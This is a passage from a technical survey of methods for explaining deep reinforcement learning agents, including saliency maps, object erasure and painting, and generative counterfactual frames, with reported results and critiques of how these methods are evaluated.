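The second metric, insertion, tests whether the pixels that a map ranks highest drive the agent's output. Huber and colleagues started with a frame of solid black or random noise and uncovered the real frame 84 pixels at a time, highest-ranked first, running the agent after each step. If the ranking is good, the output for the original action recovers quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured the Q estimate, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and the "advantage", which reflects how much better the chosen action is than the others.

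No method did well in every test. In the tests with black frames, SARFA had the best results for the advantage in three of the four games, and black squares had good results for the Q estimate. In the tests with noise, all the methods did poorly on the advantage, and for Frostbite and Space Invaders a random ranking of the pixels beat them all.

From tuning the methods beforehand, the researchers knew that the poor results with noise depended on the fill used to make the maps, meaning whatever replaces the original pixels. They therefore made new maps with grey squares and left everything else the same. For the Q estimate in Ms. Pac-Man, the average areas were:

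| Fill used to make the map | Tested with black | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same agent, frames and scoring formula, but the maps made with black squares do very well on one test and worse than a random ranking on the other, while the maps made with grey squares show the reverse. The results vary a lot from frame to frame, with standard deviations above 3 for the two high figures, but the same reversal appears in Frostbite.

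Blurring did not solve the problem. For the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA with black circles scored 1.70 in the black test and −0.74 in the noise test, while with a blur it scored 0.23 and 1.12, respectively. Huber and colleagues conclude that a map shows only how sensitive the agent is to a particular kind of edit.

Editing a patch removes the original pixels and adds new ones, and the score combines both effects in a single number. In Breakout, which has a black background, a black square over the ball gives a frame that looks much like an ordinary one without a ball. A grey square also removes the ball, but it adds a block that the agent might treat as a ball, a brick or something it has never seen. Over an empty part of the screen, a black square changes nothing and scores exactly zero, while a grey square may get a high score even though it covers only background.

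Blurring is biased toward small objects. A Gaussian blur of width 3 leaves a single bright pixel with less than 2 percent of its brightness, so a tiny ball at the center of the mask almost vanishes, while the middle of a large, evenly colored object hardly changes. A ball may therefore score higher than a wall of bricks partly because the blur changes it more.

In Huber and colleagues' insertion tests, some agents predicted strongly negative future rewards for a fully covered frame. These predictions can only be reactions to the fill. The reward was the gain in game score, and the score never falls in these games, so an agent that merely lacked information should fall back on something like an average prediction, which could not be negative. A small patch probably causes a milder reaction than a fully covered frame, but the patch's score does not show how much of it is due to that reaction.

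Later work also found that results depend on the fill. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tested their saliency method on Super Mario Bros. with four fills. The insertion score was 67.5 percent when they filled the hidden regions with the game's background, 56.9 with a blur, 54.5 with the average color and 51.7 with black. For image classifiers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that fills with a fixed value can distort tests of saliency maps, and that researchers have therefore looked for fills that resemble ordinary images. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the advice to first determine which kind of edit suits the task. For example, to test whether a Breakout agent uses the ball, a fill that matches the background is better than grey because it adds less to the frame.

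### Evaluations since 2024

Zuo and colleagues also reversed the usual test. They kept the regions that a map highlights, replaced the rest of the frame with background, and counted how often the agent still chose the same action.

| Game | Blur method | SARFA | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 16.9% | 16.9% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | 27.4% | 27.9% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% |
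| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1% | 42.4% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 76.1% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving | 92.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |

VisionMask is Zuo and colleagues' own method. It trains a second network to find regions that are enough to preserve the agent's action. This test measures almost exactly that, so VisionMask's high figures are expected. The low figures for the two older methods are more informative. Zuo and colleagues attribute them to disturbing one patch at a time, which misses the combined effect of several patches. For instance, if either of two objects is enough for the agent to choose an action, blurring one of them may change nothing.

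The test has weaknesses. Regions with intermediate scores appear as a faint blend with the background, and the agent may fail because the picture is strange. A map can also do well by highlighting nearly everything. RISE preserved the agent's action in 80 to 93 percent of frames in the six games, but its maps were spread almost evenly over the picture in the Atari games and Super Mario Bros.

Recent results on whether people learn anything from the maps are discouraging. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. People were right 22.5 percent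 of the time with SARFA maps, which is about as good as guessing, and 53 percent of the time with video clips of the agent in similar situations during training.

For all four goals, the most common answer with SARFA maps was wrong. Even people who felt "very confident" about a SARFA map were right only 24.4 percent of the time. This casts doubt on studies that ask people only whether an explanation helped. In Zuo and colleagues' survey of 63 people, for example, over 89 percent found the VisionMask maps helpful, but the survey did not check whether they had understood the agent correctly. However, SARFA maps explain the next action, and a single action may not reveal the agent's goal. The study shows that people can't infer goals from these maps, but the maps may still correctly show what affects the action.

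Saliency maps have worked better for comparing agents. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each object over many frames, for ten agents trained with each of four methods. Their main maps came from a technique that traces the output back through the network's layers without editing the frame. In Breakout, about 60 percent of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN or a close variant, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C or PPO, two other common methods.

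Beylier and colleagues then changed the color of the bricks. The DQN agents and their variants lost nearly all their reward at some points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changes to the score display and the wall, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. DQN agents that trained with a smaller store of past experience had less saliency on the bricks and were less affected by the new color.

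The blur method reproduced the DQN agents' strong preference for the bricks, but its maps were much less precise. In a custom version of Pong, it placed more than 60 percent of the saliency on the background. It also gave more weight to the agent's displayed score than the main technique did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the paddle may spill onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen.

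As with the hint pixels, comparing agents on the same frames with the same method removes some of the distortion because every agent receives the same fill, but strange patches may still disturb one agent more than another. The color test supports the claim that the DQN agents depend on how the bricks look, but it does not show that they track which bricks are left, because an unfamiliar color could make an agent fail whether or not it tracks them.

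## Erasing or painting in objects while the game runs on unchanged

A blur or grey square covers a patch of the screen regardless of what is there, so it may hide half a ghost and a piece of wall. It also adds a visible mark to the image. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by editing whole objects. They can erase a ghost and restore the background, or paint a fish where the game has none. Neither edit affects the simulator, so the invisible ghost can still catch the player, and shots pass through the painted fish.

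### Object saliency

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, built saliency maps from objects. Their method finds the objects by template matching, which slides a small sample picture, for example of a ghost, across the frame and marks the places that closely resemble it. It then covers one object at a time with the background color and runs the network again. The object's score is

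w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s is the original input, s_o is the input without object o, a is the action the agent chose, and Q is the network's estimate of future reward. Suppose the estimate is 12 for the original frame. If it falls to 11 without a certain pellet, the pellet scores +1 and counts as a "good" object. If it rises to 15 without a certain ghost, the ghost scores −3 and counts as "bad". The half-squared-change score of Greydanus and colleagues doesn't make this distinction. As with White's queen in the chess example, however, an object can get a large score without affecting the agent's choice.

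Erasing some objects leaves an image that looks like normal play. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets constantly, so erasing one makes the maze look as it might slightly later in the game, except that the score hasn't risen. By contrast, erasing Ms. Pac-Man herself leaves a maze without the character the player controls. Atrey and colleagues classify most pixel edits as distortions that don't change the game state, but they allow that masking an object may sometimes amount to changing it.

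Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people, who watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped at a junction and predicted the agent's next turn. People shown object saliency maps after the clip were right 58.0 percent of the time, and those shown ordinary screenshots were right 56.5 percent of the time, which is not a significant difference. The maps helped in some clips. In one, 75 percent of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60 percent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down toward pellets. In another clip, the screenshot group did better.

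Erasing an object can also correct an explanation that seems obvious. Zuo and colleagues describe an agent in the racing game Enduro that moves left, apparently to avoid a blue car. When they removed the car from the frame, the agent still moved left but also accelerated. In this frame, the car seems to explain why the agent did not accelerate, but not why it moved left.

### Filling the gap with a plausible picture

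Many Atari backgrounds are plain, so one color is enough to cover an object. In a photograph, the researcher has to invent whatever was behind it. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative model, a network that produces images, to complete the picture. They wanted to know how a classifier would label an image if it could not see a region r. Write x_r for the pixels in the region and x_rest for the others. The probability of label c is then an average over everything that might plausibly fill the region:

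p(c | x_rest) = E[ p(c | x_rest, x_r) ], with x_r drawn from p(x_r | x_rest)

The generative model supplies the samples of x_r. To make a saliency map, the method gives each pixel its own probability of being dropped. It adjusts these probabilities until it finds a small region that preserves the classifier's confidence in the label when the generative model fills in the rest.

Chang and colleagues compared several fills on 50,000 photographs. On one measure, a map gets a lower, better score if it marks a small area and the classifier can still label the photograph correctly from that area alone. The strongest generative model scored −0.021, against 0.766 for a blur. A second measure compares the marked area with a box that people drew around the object. Here the same model did worse than the blur, with errors in 57.0 percent of images against 51.6 percent. They explain that their maps mark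 small, informative details, while people draw boxes around whole objects.

They also acknowledge that the method can only be as good as its generative model. In a game, even a very good model can cause a problem. Suppose a researcher cuts the ball out of a Pong frame and uses a model trained on ordinary Pong frames to fill the hole. There is always one ball during a rally, and no other ball is visible, so a ball is the most plausible content for the hole and the model may well paint it back in. This kind of in-filling estimates what the agent would do if it could not see the region, not what it would do if the ball were gone.

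Models trained to remove objects avoid this problem. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used one to edit the camera images given to driving models that write a reason for their next maneuver and then plan a path. They removed the object that the model had named in its reason, such as a stopped truck. For one model, Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained partly with reinforcement learning, removing 157 objects took 1,332 masks because each object appeared in several frames and often in several cameras. The removal tool also erased shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of a vehicle's taillights.

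After the edit, the models no longer mentioned the missing object, but their paths did not always match their new reasons. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right because of a truck to nudging left after the edit removed the truck, but its path stayed about the same. This may be partly because the researchers left unchanged another input, the record of the car's recent motion, which would still show any steering around the truck that had already begun. But that can't explain every mismatch, because even in unedited scenes Alpamayo-1.5 followed its stated direction in only 71 of 155 cases.

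### Adding an object to test for memorization

Atari games are repetitive, and an agent can score well by repeating a route that worked in training. Researchers can test for this by adding an object the agent has not encountered at that place or time.

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built a version of DQN that compares each input with a set of stored patterns, which they could turn back into images. For Ms. Pac-Man, these images showed yellow blobs in many places, and they suspected that the agent had memorized which way to go from each position. The images alone were weak evidence, since choosing actions by how closely the images matched the current frame reproduced the agent's choice at most about 31 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random choices. The researchers therefore added a pellet right next to a route the agent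 had followed in training. The agent ignored it and continued along its usual route.

Accounts differ on how the pellet got there. The paper's main text says the researchers "simply add" it, and Atrey and colleagues describe the test as a manipulation of pixels. But the paper's supplement says the software gave no access to the game state, so such situations had to come from human play. The pellet was probably real and left uneaten by a human player. Either way, the result fits the memorization hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because an agent might also leave a single pellet for later.

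In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) painted a fish into the picture at the start of an episode of Seaquest, where the player's submarine shoots fish. The fish came from the left, which never happens at that point in an episode during training. The agent moved toward the fish, fired and turned away. The fish was still there, so the agent turned back and fired again. Mott and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to new objects and does not just repeat fixed patterns.

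The first shot supports this conclusion, although the paper shows only one such sequence. The second shot adds less support. Mott and colleagues describe the agent as observing that it had failed to destroy the fish, but an agent that fires at any fish it sees would also fire again, even with no memory of the first shot.

### When it makes no difference how the frame was made

Consider an agent that has no memory and receives one frame at a time. A researcher paints a coin into a frame and gets a new frame f′. Suppose that the game also has a state s′, with a real coin in that place, for which the renderer draws exactly the same picture, so that F(s′) = f′. Then

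π(f′) = π(F(s′))

where π gives the agent's action probabilities. The network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same output. For this agent and this frame, a state edit reveals nothing about the immediate response that paint would not. Atrey and colleagues, who argue for state edits, note that researchers without access to the simulator could produce all the brick layouts in one of their Breakout tests by manipulating pixels, though with more work.

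The two pictures need to match only in the form the network receives. If the painted coin is slightly the wrong color but the error disappears when the frame is converted to greyscale, the argument still holds.

The two kinds of edit differ in that a state edit guarantees that a matching game state exists, while a painted frame may have none. Annasamy and Sycara made such a frame by combining several training frames and keeping the brightest value at each pixel, so that Ms. Pac-Man appeared in several places at once. They acknowledge that this is "not a valid state". A researcher with access to the simulator can check a painted frame by setting up the matching state and comparing the two pictures.

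Whether an edit changes the observation or the simulator state can also affect the other frames or memories that the agent holds, and it affects what happens next in the game.

### Editing one frame or every frame

A one-off edit changes the input at a single moment. For a saliency map, the researcher usually edits a copy of the input, records the network's output and discards the copy, so the edit has no later effects. If the edited image instead enters an agent's normal four-image input stack, it stays there for four decisions. An object painted into that image seems to appear suddenly and then vanish.

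With moving objects, a one-off edit can also give a false speed. Suppose a ball moves down four rows from one image to the next, and a researcher wants to show it at row 104. These are three ways to edit the stack:

| Edit | Ball's row in the four images, oldest first | Apparent motion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52, 56, 60, 64 | 4 rows per image |
| Move the ball in the newest image only | 52, 56, 60, 104 | a jump of 44 rows |
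| Use the edited image four times | 104, 104, 104, 104 | none |
| Move the ball by 40 rows in every image | 92, 96, 100, 104 | 4 rows per image |

An agent that uses the ball's speed to predict where it will land could respond badly to a ball that jumps or stays still, even if it tracks the ball well in ordinary play. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) repeats one altered frame four times, which makes the ball motionless. Moving the ball by the same amount in all four images preserves its speed, but other objects may not match its new position. In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle would still be level with the ball's original position.

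The same issue affects object saliency. Iyer and colleagues' agents received four frames, but the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers masked an object in all of them. If they masked only the newest, a ghost would appear in three frames and be missing from the fourth, so the ghost's saliency score would partly measure the agent's response to its sudden disappearance.

In a persistent edit, the researcher changes every frame while the game continues, as in the test with the invisible Pong opponent. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) uses such edits to improve a robot's performance. The system finds and alters regions of the camera image that are irrelevant to the task but affect the robot's policy. Distracting objects and backgrounds reduced success by up to 40 percent without the edits, but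 with them the robots performed nearly as well as they did without distractions. The mismatch between the image and the world probably does little harm here because the robot doesn't need the altered objects, though it could still bump into one.

If the object matters to the task, the researcher also has to decide how it behaves. A painted fish has to swim at a plausible speed, pass behind other objects and perhaps disappear when a shot reaches it. The more of these rules the researcher adds, the more the edit resembles a second simulator on top of the first. But the original simulator still determines the rewards and collisions. A painted coin gives no points when the player touches it, and enemy shots pass through it even if real coins would stop them.

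### Agents that remember

Some agents, including those of Greydanus and colleagues, use a recurrent network, which has a memory. At each step, the network combines the new frame f_t with its previous memory h_{t−1} to produce a new memory h_t, which determines the action. An edited frame can therefore influence the agent long after the frame is gone. The equivalence argument holds for these agents only if both the memory and the frame are the same.

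In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) painted objects into Seaquest for an agent of this kind. The submarine has limited oxygen and must surface to refill it. Before it had refilled, they painted in a full oxygen gauge. The submarine kept rising in the next two frames that the paper shows, then descended.

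The agent's memory of the low gauge may explain the delay, since a single frame with a full gauge contradicted the frames just before it. But the paper shows only one sequence and doesn't compare the agent with one that lacks memory. The descent suggests that the agent responds to the picture of the gauge. It was a poor move in the actual game, where the supply was still low.

In a second test, Itaya and colleagues painted a fish back in just after the agent had destroyed it, and the agent attacked it again. The fish looked normal, but its return did not fit the agent's recent history.

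An agent's memory can also hold more than images. Mott and colleagues' agent receives its previous action and reward along with each frame. When it fires at a painted fish, it gets no reward for the hit, and this information enters its memory. So even a perfectly painted object can differ from a real one as soon as the agent interacts with it.

Atrey and colleagues expect that repeated edits would not work well with recurrent agents, because these agents can memorize. For one-off edits, a researcher can avoid this problem by saving the agent's memory before each edit and restoring it afterward. This does not work for a persistent edit, because the agent has to remember the edited frames to keep playing.

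### When a state edit contradicts the past

State edits can cause the same conflicts, as with the jumping ball. If a researcher adds a real coin to a corridor mid-episode, the older images in the stack still show the corridor empty, and a recurrent agent may remember it as empty from much earlier. Until the agent or something else in the game interacts with the coin, the agent's situation is the same as if the researcher had painted the coin in at that moment. Researchers can deal with the conflict in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

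One way is to edit the game at reset, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar. This tests the agent only at the start of an episode. The researcher can set up a position from late in the game, but an agent with memory will lack the experience it would normally have gained by that point.

The researcher can also redraw the stack by setting the simulator to a slightly earlier state that already includes the change, then running it forward so that the renderer draws all four images. To test a ball at row 104, for instance, the researcher can start it at row 92 and let it fly. For a recurrent agent, the researcher may have to replay the whole episode with the coin present, repeating the agent's original actions while its memory builds up. But if the agent would have acted differently with the coin in view, the replay gives it a history that its own policy would not have produced.

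The researcher can also let the game run on before measuring. Once four new images have arrived, the stack contains none from before the edit. But by then the ball has moved and the opponent may have reacted to it, so more than one variable has changed. A recurrent agent may also retain information about the old situation for much longer, so no fixed waiting time is sure to be enough.

### A coin in the game and a coin in the picture

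An invented example, with invented figures, shows what researchers can learn by combining the two kinds of edit. In a maze game, a corridor leads to a fork. In most training episodes, a coin lies in the left branch, where it is visible from the start. The player earns a point by touching the coin, which then disappears. The agent has a recurrent memory and receives its previous reward as input. The researcher makes every edit at reset, maintains it throughout the episode, and counts how often the agent turns left.

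| | Coin in the picture | No coin in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin in the game** | Ordinary play: 95% turn left | Coin erased from every frame: 40% turn left |
| **No coin in the game** | Coin painted into every frame: 95% turn left | Coin deleted from the simulator: 40% turn left |

Until the agent reaches the coin's position, the two rows must agree, apart from chance variation, because the agent receives the same frames and builds up the same memory whether or not the simulator contains a coin. If the painted coin attracts the agent less often than the real one, the researcher should suspect a mistake in the painting or some other effect of the coin on the game, such as a change in an enemy's route.

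The difference between the columns is the effect of seeing the coin, which raises the share of left turns from 40 to 95 percent. The left turns in the 40 percent case can't come from sight or memory of a coin, because the agent has not seen one in that episode. They reflect habit or some other feature of the maze that the agent associates with going left.

To measure memory, the researcher leaves the coin visible for most of the corridor and erases it shortly before the fork. If the agent now turns left 75 percent of the time, the 35 percentage points above the habit figure of 40 percent come from its memory of the coin. An agent with only a four-image stack should return to 40 percent as soon as the images showing the coin have left the stack.

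After the agent reaches the coin's position, each cell gives different information:

- **Coin in both.** The agent earns a point, the coin disappears, and play continues. Sight, memory and habit could all have led the agent there, so this cell alone can't separate them.
- **Coin only in the picture.** The agent earns nothing, and the coin remains visible. An agent that relies on sight alone may keep returning to it. If the agent leaves for good while the coin is still in view, it probably remembers that the coin gave no reward. The researcher has to interpret this carefully, because the real game never shows a player standing on a coin that stays there.
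- **Coin only in the game.** The agent earns a point at a spot that looks empty. Its first visit reflects habit. If it later returns to the same spot more often than an agent that found nothing there, it probably remembers the reward.
- **Coin in neither.** The agent finds nothing, as the picture led it to expect. Its first visit also reflects habit, and its later behavior is the baseline for the agent that found the invisible coin.

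A state edit changes the game and the picture together, so the two always agree. Only an observation edit can make them disagree, by painting in a coin that isn't in the game or erasing one that is. These mismatches let a researcher separate the effect of seeing a coin from the effect of collecting one.

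## Counterfactual frames made by generative models

To paint a coin into a frame, a researcher must already suspect that coins matter. With a generative model, the researcher chooses a response, such as "up" instead of "down", and the method automatically searches for a frame that produces that response. Researchers call the result a counterfactual frame if it is meant to show what would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise. These frames are observation edits, so the game might be unable to render them.

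### Searching for good and bad situations

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched for frames that an agent values highly or poorly. When they adjusted the pixels directly, they got patterns that looked nothing like the game. They therefore trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a frame s into a short code, here based on 100 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds a frame ŝ from the code. The set of possible codes is the latent space. Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

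L = L_p + 0.001 L_a + 0.0001 KL

- L_p is the squared difference between s and ŝ, weighted by a saliency map of the agent. Errors count most in the pixels that affect the agent's output.
- L_a is the squared difference between the agent's outputs for s and for ŝ.
- KL keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that a code drawn at random also gives a usable frame.

A plain autoencoder tends to lose the ball in Pong, because a few wrong pixels barely increase the total error. Rupprecht and colleagues measured the damage by making agents play from rebuilt frames instead of the originals. These are the average scores over 20 runs:

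| Frames the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Rebuilt by a plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Rebuilt after training with saliency-weighted L_p only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Rebuilt after training with the full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

With the full loss, the Pong agent played as well as before, but the Q*bert agent still lost half its score. Even the Pong result doesn't prove that the reconstructed frames are accurate, because L_a rewards the decoder for any frame that gets the right output from the agent, including one with small errors that help produce that output. The test also covers only reconstructions of frames from play, while the search goes on to use codes that no such frame produced.

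The search starts from a random code x. The decoder draws a frame, the agent evaluates it, and gradient descent, a method of repeated small adjustments, changes x to reduce

E(x) = T(q) + αR(x)

where q is the list of the agent's estimates, one per action, and R keeps x close to the bell-curve distribution. The researcher chooses the target T. To find situations with poor prospects, Rupprecht and colleagues used a smooth version of the highest estimate:

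T(q) = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

For estimates of 1 and 3 and β = 1, T is about 2.76, close to the larger estimate. Reducing T therefore tends to produce frames where even the best action has a low estimate. Other targets tend to produce frames where every action has a high estimate, where one action has a much higher estimate than another, or where one chosen action has a high estimate.

In Seaquest, the researchers searched for frames that favored each action in turn. Many of these frames showed a nearly empty oxygen gauge, whichever action they favored, although only going up makes sense when oxygen is low. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, then watched it play and found that it mostly died by suffocation.

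They also trained an agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 frames in which the agent's prospects were poor. The frames showed other cars, red lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. To check whether the agent had failed to learn this danger, they altered the simulator so that people crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran into them.

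The check was necessary because the autoencoder had learned only from scenes with careful pedestrians, so it might have been unable to generate a near-collision even if the agent had learned to avoid one. The altered simulator removed this doubt by putting pedestrians in the car's path and rendering them as usual.

### Altering a frame until the agent prefers another action

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, started from a particular frame and looked for a small change that would make the agent choose another action. They divided the agent's network into two parts. The first part, A, turns the frame stack into a list of internal numbers z. The last layer, π, turns z into action probabilities. Around this fixed agent, they trained several other networks with four losses, each averaged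 over the training frames:

- L_AE = ‖G(E(s), π(z)) − s‖²
- L_D = ‖D(E(s)) − π(z)‖²
- L_Adv = −λH(D(E(s)))
- L_WAE = ‖D_w(E_w(z)) − z‖² + MMD

The encoder E compresses the current frame s to 16 numbers. The generator G redraws the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. With L_AE alone, G would learn to redraw the frame without the probabilities, since E(s) contains enough information. The second and third losses prevent this. A discriminator D learns to predict the agent's probabilities from E(s), while E learns to make D's prediction as uncertain as possible, as measured by the entropy H. E(s) then loses the details that predict the action, and G has to get them from the probabilities.

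The last loss trains a second autoencoder, E_w and D_w, which compresses the agent's internal numbers z. The term MMD shapes the distribution of its codes so that small steps in the latent space tend to give realistic results. To find a counterfactual for a new action a′, the method looks for a code z_w that minimizes

‖z_w − E_w(z)‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

The first term keeps the code close to the original, and the second makes a′ more probable. The generator then produces a frame from the original E(s) and the new action probabilities.

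In one Seaquest example, the new action was to turn the submarine around and fire, and the generator added an enemy on the left. In another, it drew two submarines, although the training frames never contained more than one. Olson and colleagues describe this as the generator's best prediction from its inputs. It probably happened because E(s) still contained information about the submarine's old position, while the new probabilities fitted a different one. Small objects such as shots also disappeared from some frames.

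The search guarantees only that the agent's last layer selects a′ when given the altered activations. *GANterfactual-RL* points out that no loss term requires the agent to choose a′ when given the generated frame.

Olson and colleagues asked 30 people with no expertise in machine learning to rate images from Space Invaders on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Frames from the full method averaged 4.00, frames from a simplified version 1.93 and actual game frames 4.97. The difference between the full method and the actual game was not statistically significant, but a gap of almost one point is little evidence that the two looked the same.

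In the second study, 60 people had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The researchers had trained the flawed agent with its own ship masked out of the picture. The two agents scored about equally, and the flaw was hard to see in videos. After watching the videos, half the people saw generated frames and the other half saw real ones. To find the real frames, the researchers searched 25 million time steps of play for situations in which the agent chose another action, and picked the one with the most similar internal representation.

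| Explanation | Found the flawed agent, before | Found the flawed agent, after | Named the exact flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real nearest-neighbor frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The fall from 63 to 47 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the real frames may not have made people worse at the task, but they clearly helped less than the generated ones. Even among 25 million steps, the nearest match could have many more or fewer enemies than the original frame, and people could not tell which difference mattered. The generated frames stayed close to the original, and the ship never moved in those made for the flawed agent.

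The two groups differed both in whether they saw real or generated frames and in how the researchers chose the alternative actions. The researchers picked the most visible change for the generated frames and the closest match for the real ones. They also set λ to 100 for the flawed agent, instead of the 50 that worked for most agents, to make its generated changes easier to see. The study tests what people can work out from the frames, but not whether the agent would take the action each frame is supposed to produce.

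### Turning one action's frames into another's

*GANterfactual-RL* uses the action more directly in training its generator. The method borrows from image translation, in which a network learns, for example, to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras without changing the background. Each action defines a domain of all the frames in which the agent chose it. To investigate why the agent moved Ms. Pac-Man left, a user can have the network translate the frame from the "left" domain to the "right" domain.

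The method uses StarGAN, an existing network design that handles many domains at once. A generator G receives a frame s and a new action a′ and draws a new frame. A discriminator learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict which action the agent chose for a frame. The generator's loss combines three aims:

L_G = L_adv + L_cls + 10 L_rec

- L_adv falls when the discriminator rates the generated frames as more realistic.
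- L_cls = −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)) falls when the discriminator assigns the new frame to action a′.
- L_rec = ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ falls when translating the new frame back to the original action a restores the original frame. This discourages changes unrelated to the action.

The agent only supplies the action labels for the training frames and does not appear in the loss, so the method works for any agent, even one whose internals the researcher can't inspect.

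The main measure of success is validity, the share of generated frames that make the agent choose the intended action when fed back to it. The study tested three Ms. Pac-Man agents and the two Space Invaders agents from Olson and colleagues' study. Validity was between 46 and 70 percent, compared with 17 to 28 percent for Olson and colleagues' method. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, validity fell from 59 to 45 percent without data preparation steps such as removing duplicate frames and balancing the number of frames per action.

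In the accompanying user study, people tried to work out the goals of three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one trained on the normal game score, one trained only to eat power pills and one trained only to avoid dying to ghosts. They saw five frames from each agent and picked the objects they thought mattered most to it, for a maximum score of 3. The average score was 0.80 without counterfactual frames, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' frames and 1.65 with StarGAN frames.

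The improvement from 0.80 to 1.65 is substantial, but the groups were not entirely comparable. Each began with 30 people. The researchers excluded none from the group without counterfactuals, two from the group with Olson and colleagues' frames and seven from the StarGAN group. People could be excluded for never looking at the counterfactual frames, which could not apply to the group without them, so the StarGAN group may have ended up with more attentive people. The frames also did not help people choose the best agent for a given task, and some people complained about visual artifacts.

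### Four copies of the same frame

The StarGAN generator learned from single frames, but the agents received four at a time. To feed a generated frame back to the agent, the researchers copied it four times, which removes all motion, so an approaching ghost looks the same as a retreating one.

This affects the validity figures, because an agent may change its action in response to the generated ghost or because everything has stopped moving. A simple control would be to copy the unaltered frame four times and count how often the agent's action changes. If it changes in 20 percent of cases, the missing motion could account for a good part of an apparent success rate of 50 percent. The missing motion could also lower validity by making the agent reject a new action that it would have chosen with the right motion.

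Training on single frames causes a related problem. Suppose the agent moves up when a ball in the middle of the screen is rising and down when it is falling. The two situations can produce the same current frame with different action labels, so the generator cannot learn from that frame what distinguishes "up" from "down". Olson and colleagues' generator also received only the current frame, although the agent computed its internal numbers from all four frames.

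Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, generated all four grey frames together. They also used a saliency map to guide the changes. If m gives the saliency of each pixel between 0 and 1, one part of their loss is

L_fuse = ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁

where s is the original stack, s′ is the altered one and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. Changing a pixel with saliency 0.9 adds only a tenth of the change to the loss, while changing a pixel with saliency 0 adds all of it. The changes therefore concentrate where the agent is sensitive. If the saliency map misses an important object, however, this loss discourages the generator from changing that object.

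The discriminator also takes the whole stack as input, so it can penalize motion that never occurs in play. But no part of the loss requires objects to move at possible speeds, and the paper's measures of success don't test this separately.

Samadi and colleagues compared their method with the two earlier ones on three agents per game, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C:

| Game | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
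|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

For Space Invaders, the validity of Olson and colleagues' method is between 71 and 100 percent in this study, but 17 or 18 percent in the GANterfactual-RL study. The agents and settings differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but the figures clearly depend on more than the method.

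The highest figures are also misleading. Samadi and colleagues found that in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, Olson and colleagues' method had overfitted and produced the same scenes repeatedly. A generator can score 100 percent by returning one picture that always makes the agent go left, whatever the original frame, but that picture can't be used to explain the agent's original decision. In Pong, Olson and colleagues' method drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1.

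### How a search for a new action can find errors

Suppose a researcher considers 1,000 small edits to a Pong frame. In 20 of them, the ball has moved far enough that the agent should change its action, and it always does. In the other 980, the agent should keep the same action, but it switches in 49 of them, or 5 percent. The agent has responded correctly to about 95 percent of the edits. But if the researcher keeps only the 69 edits that changed the action, 49 of them, or 71 percent, are errors.

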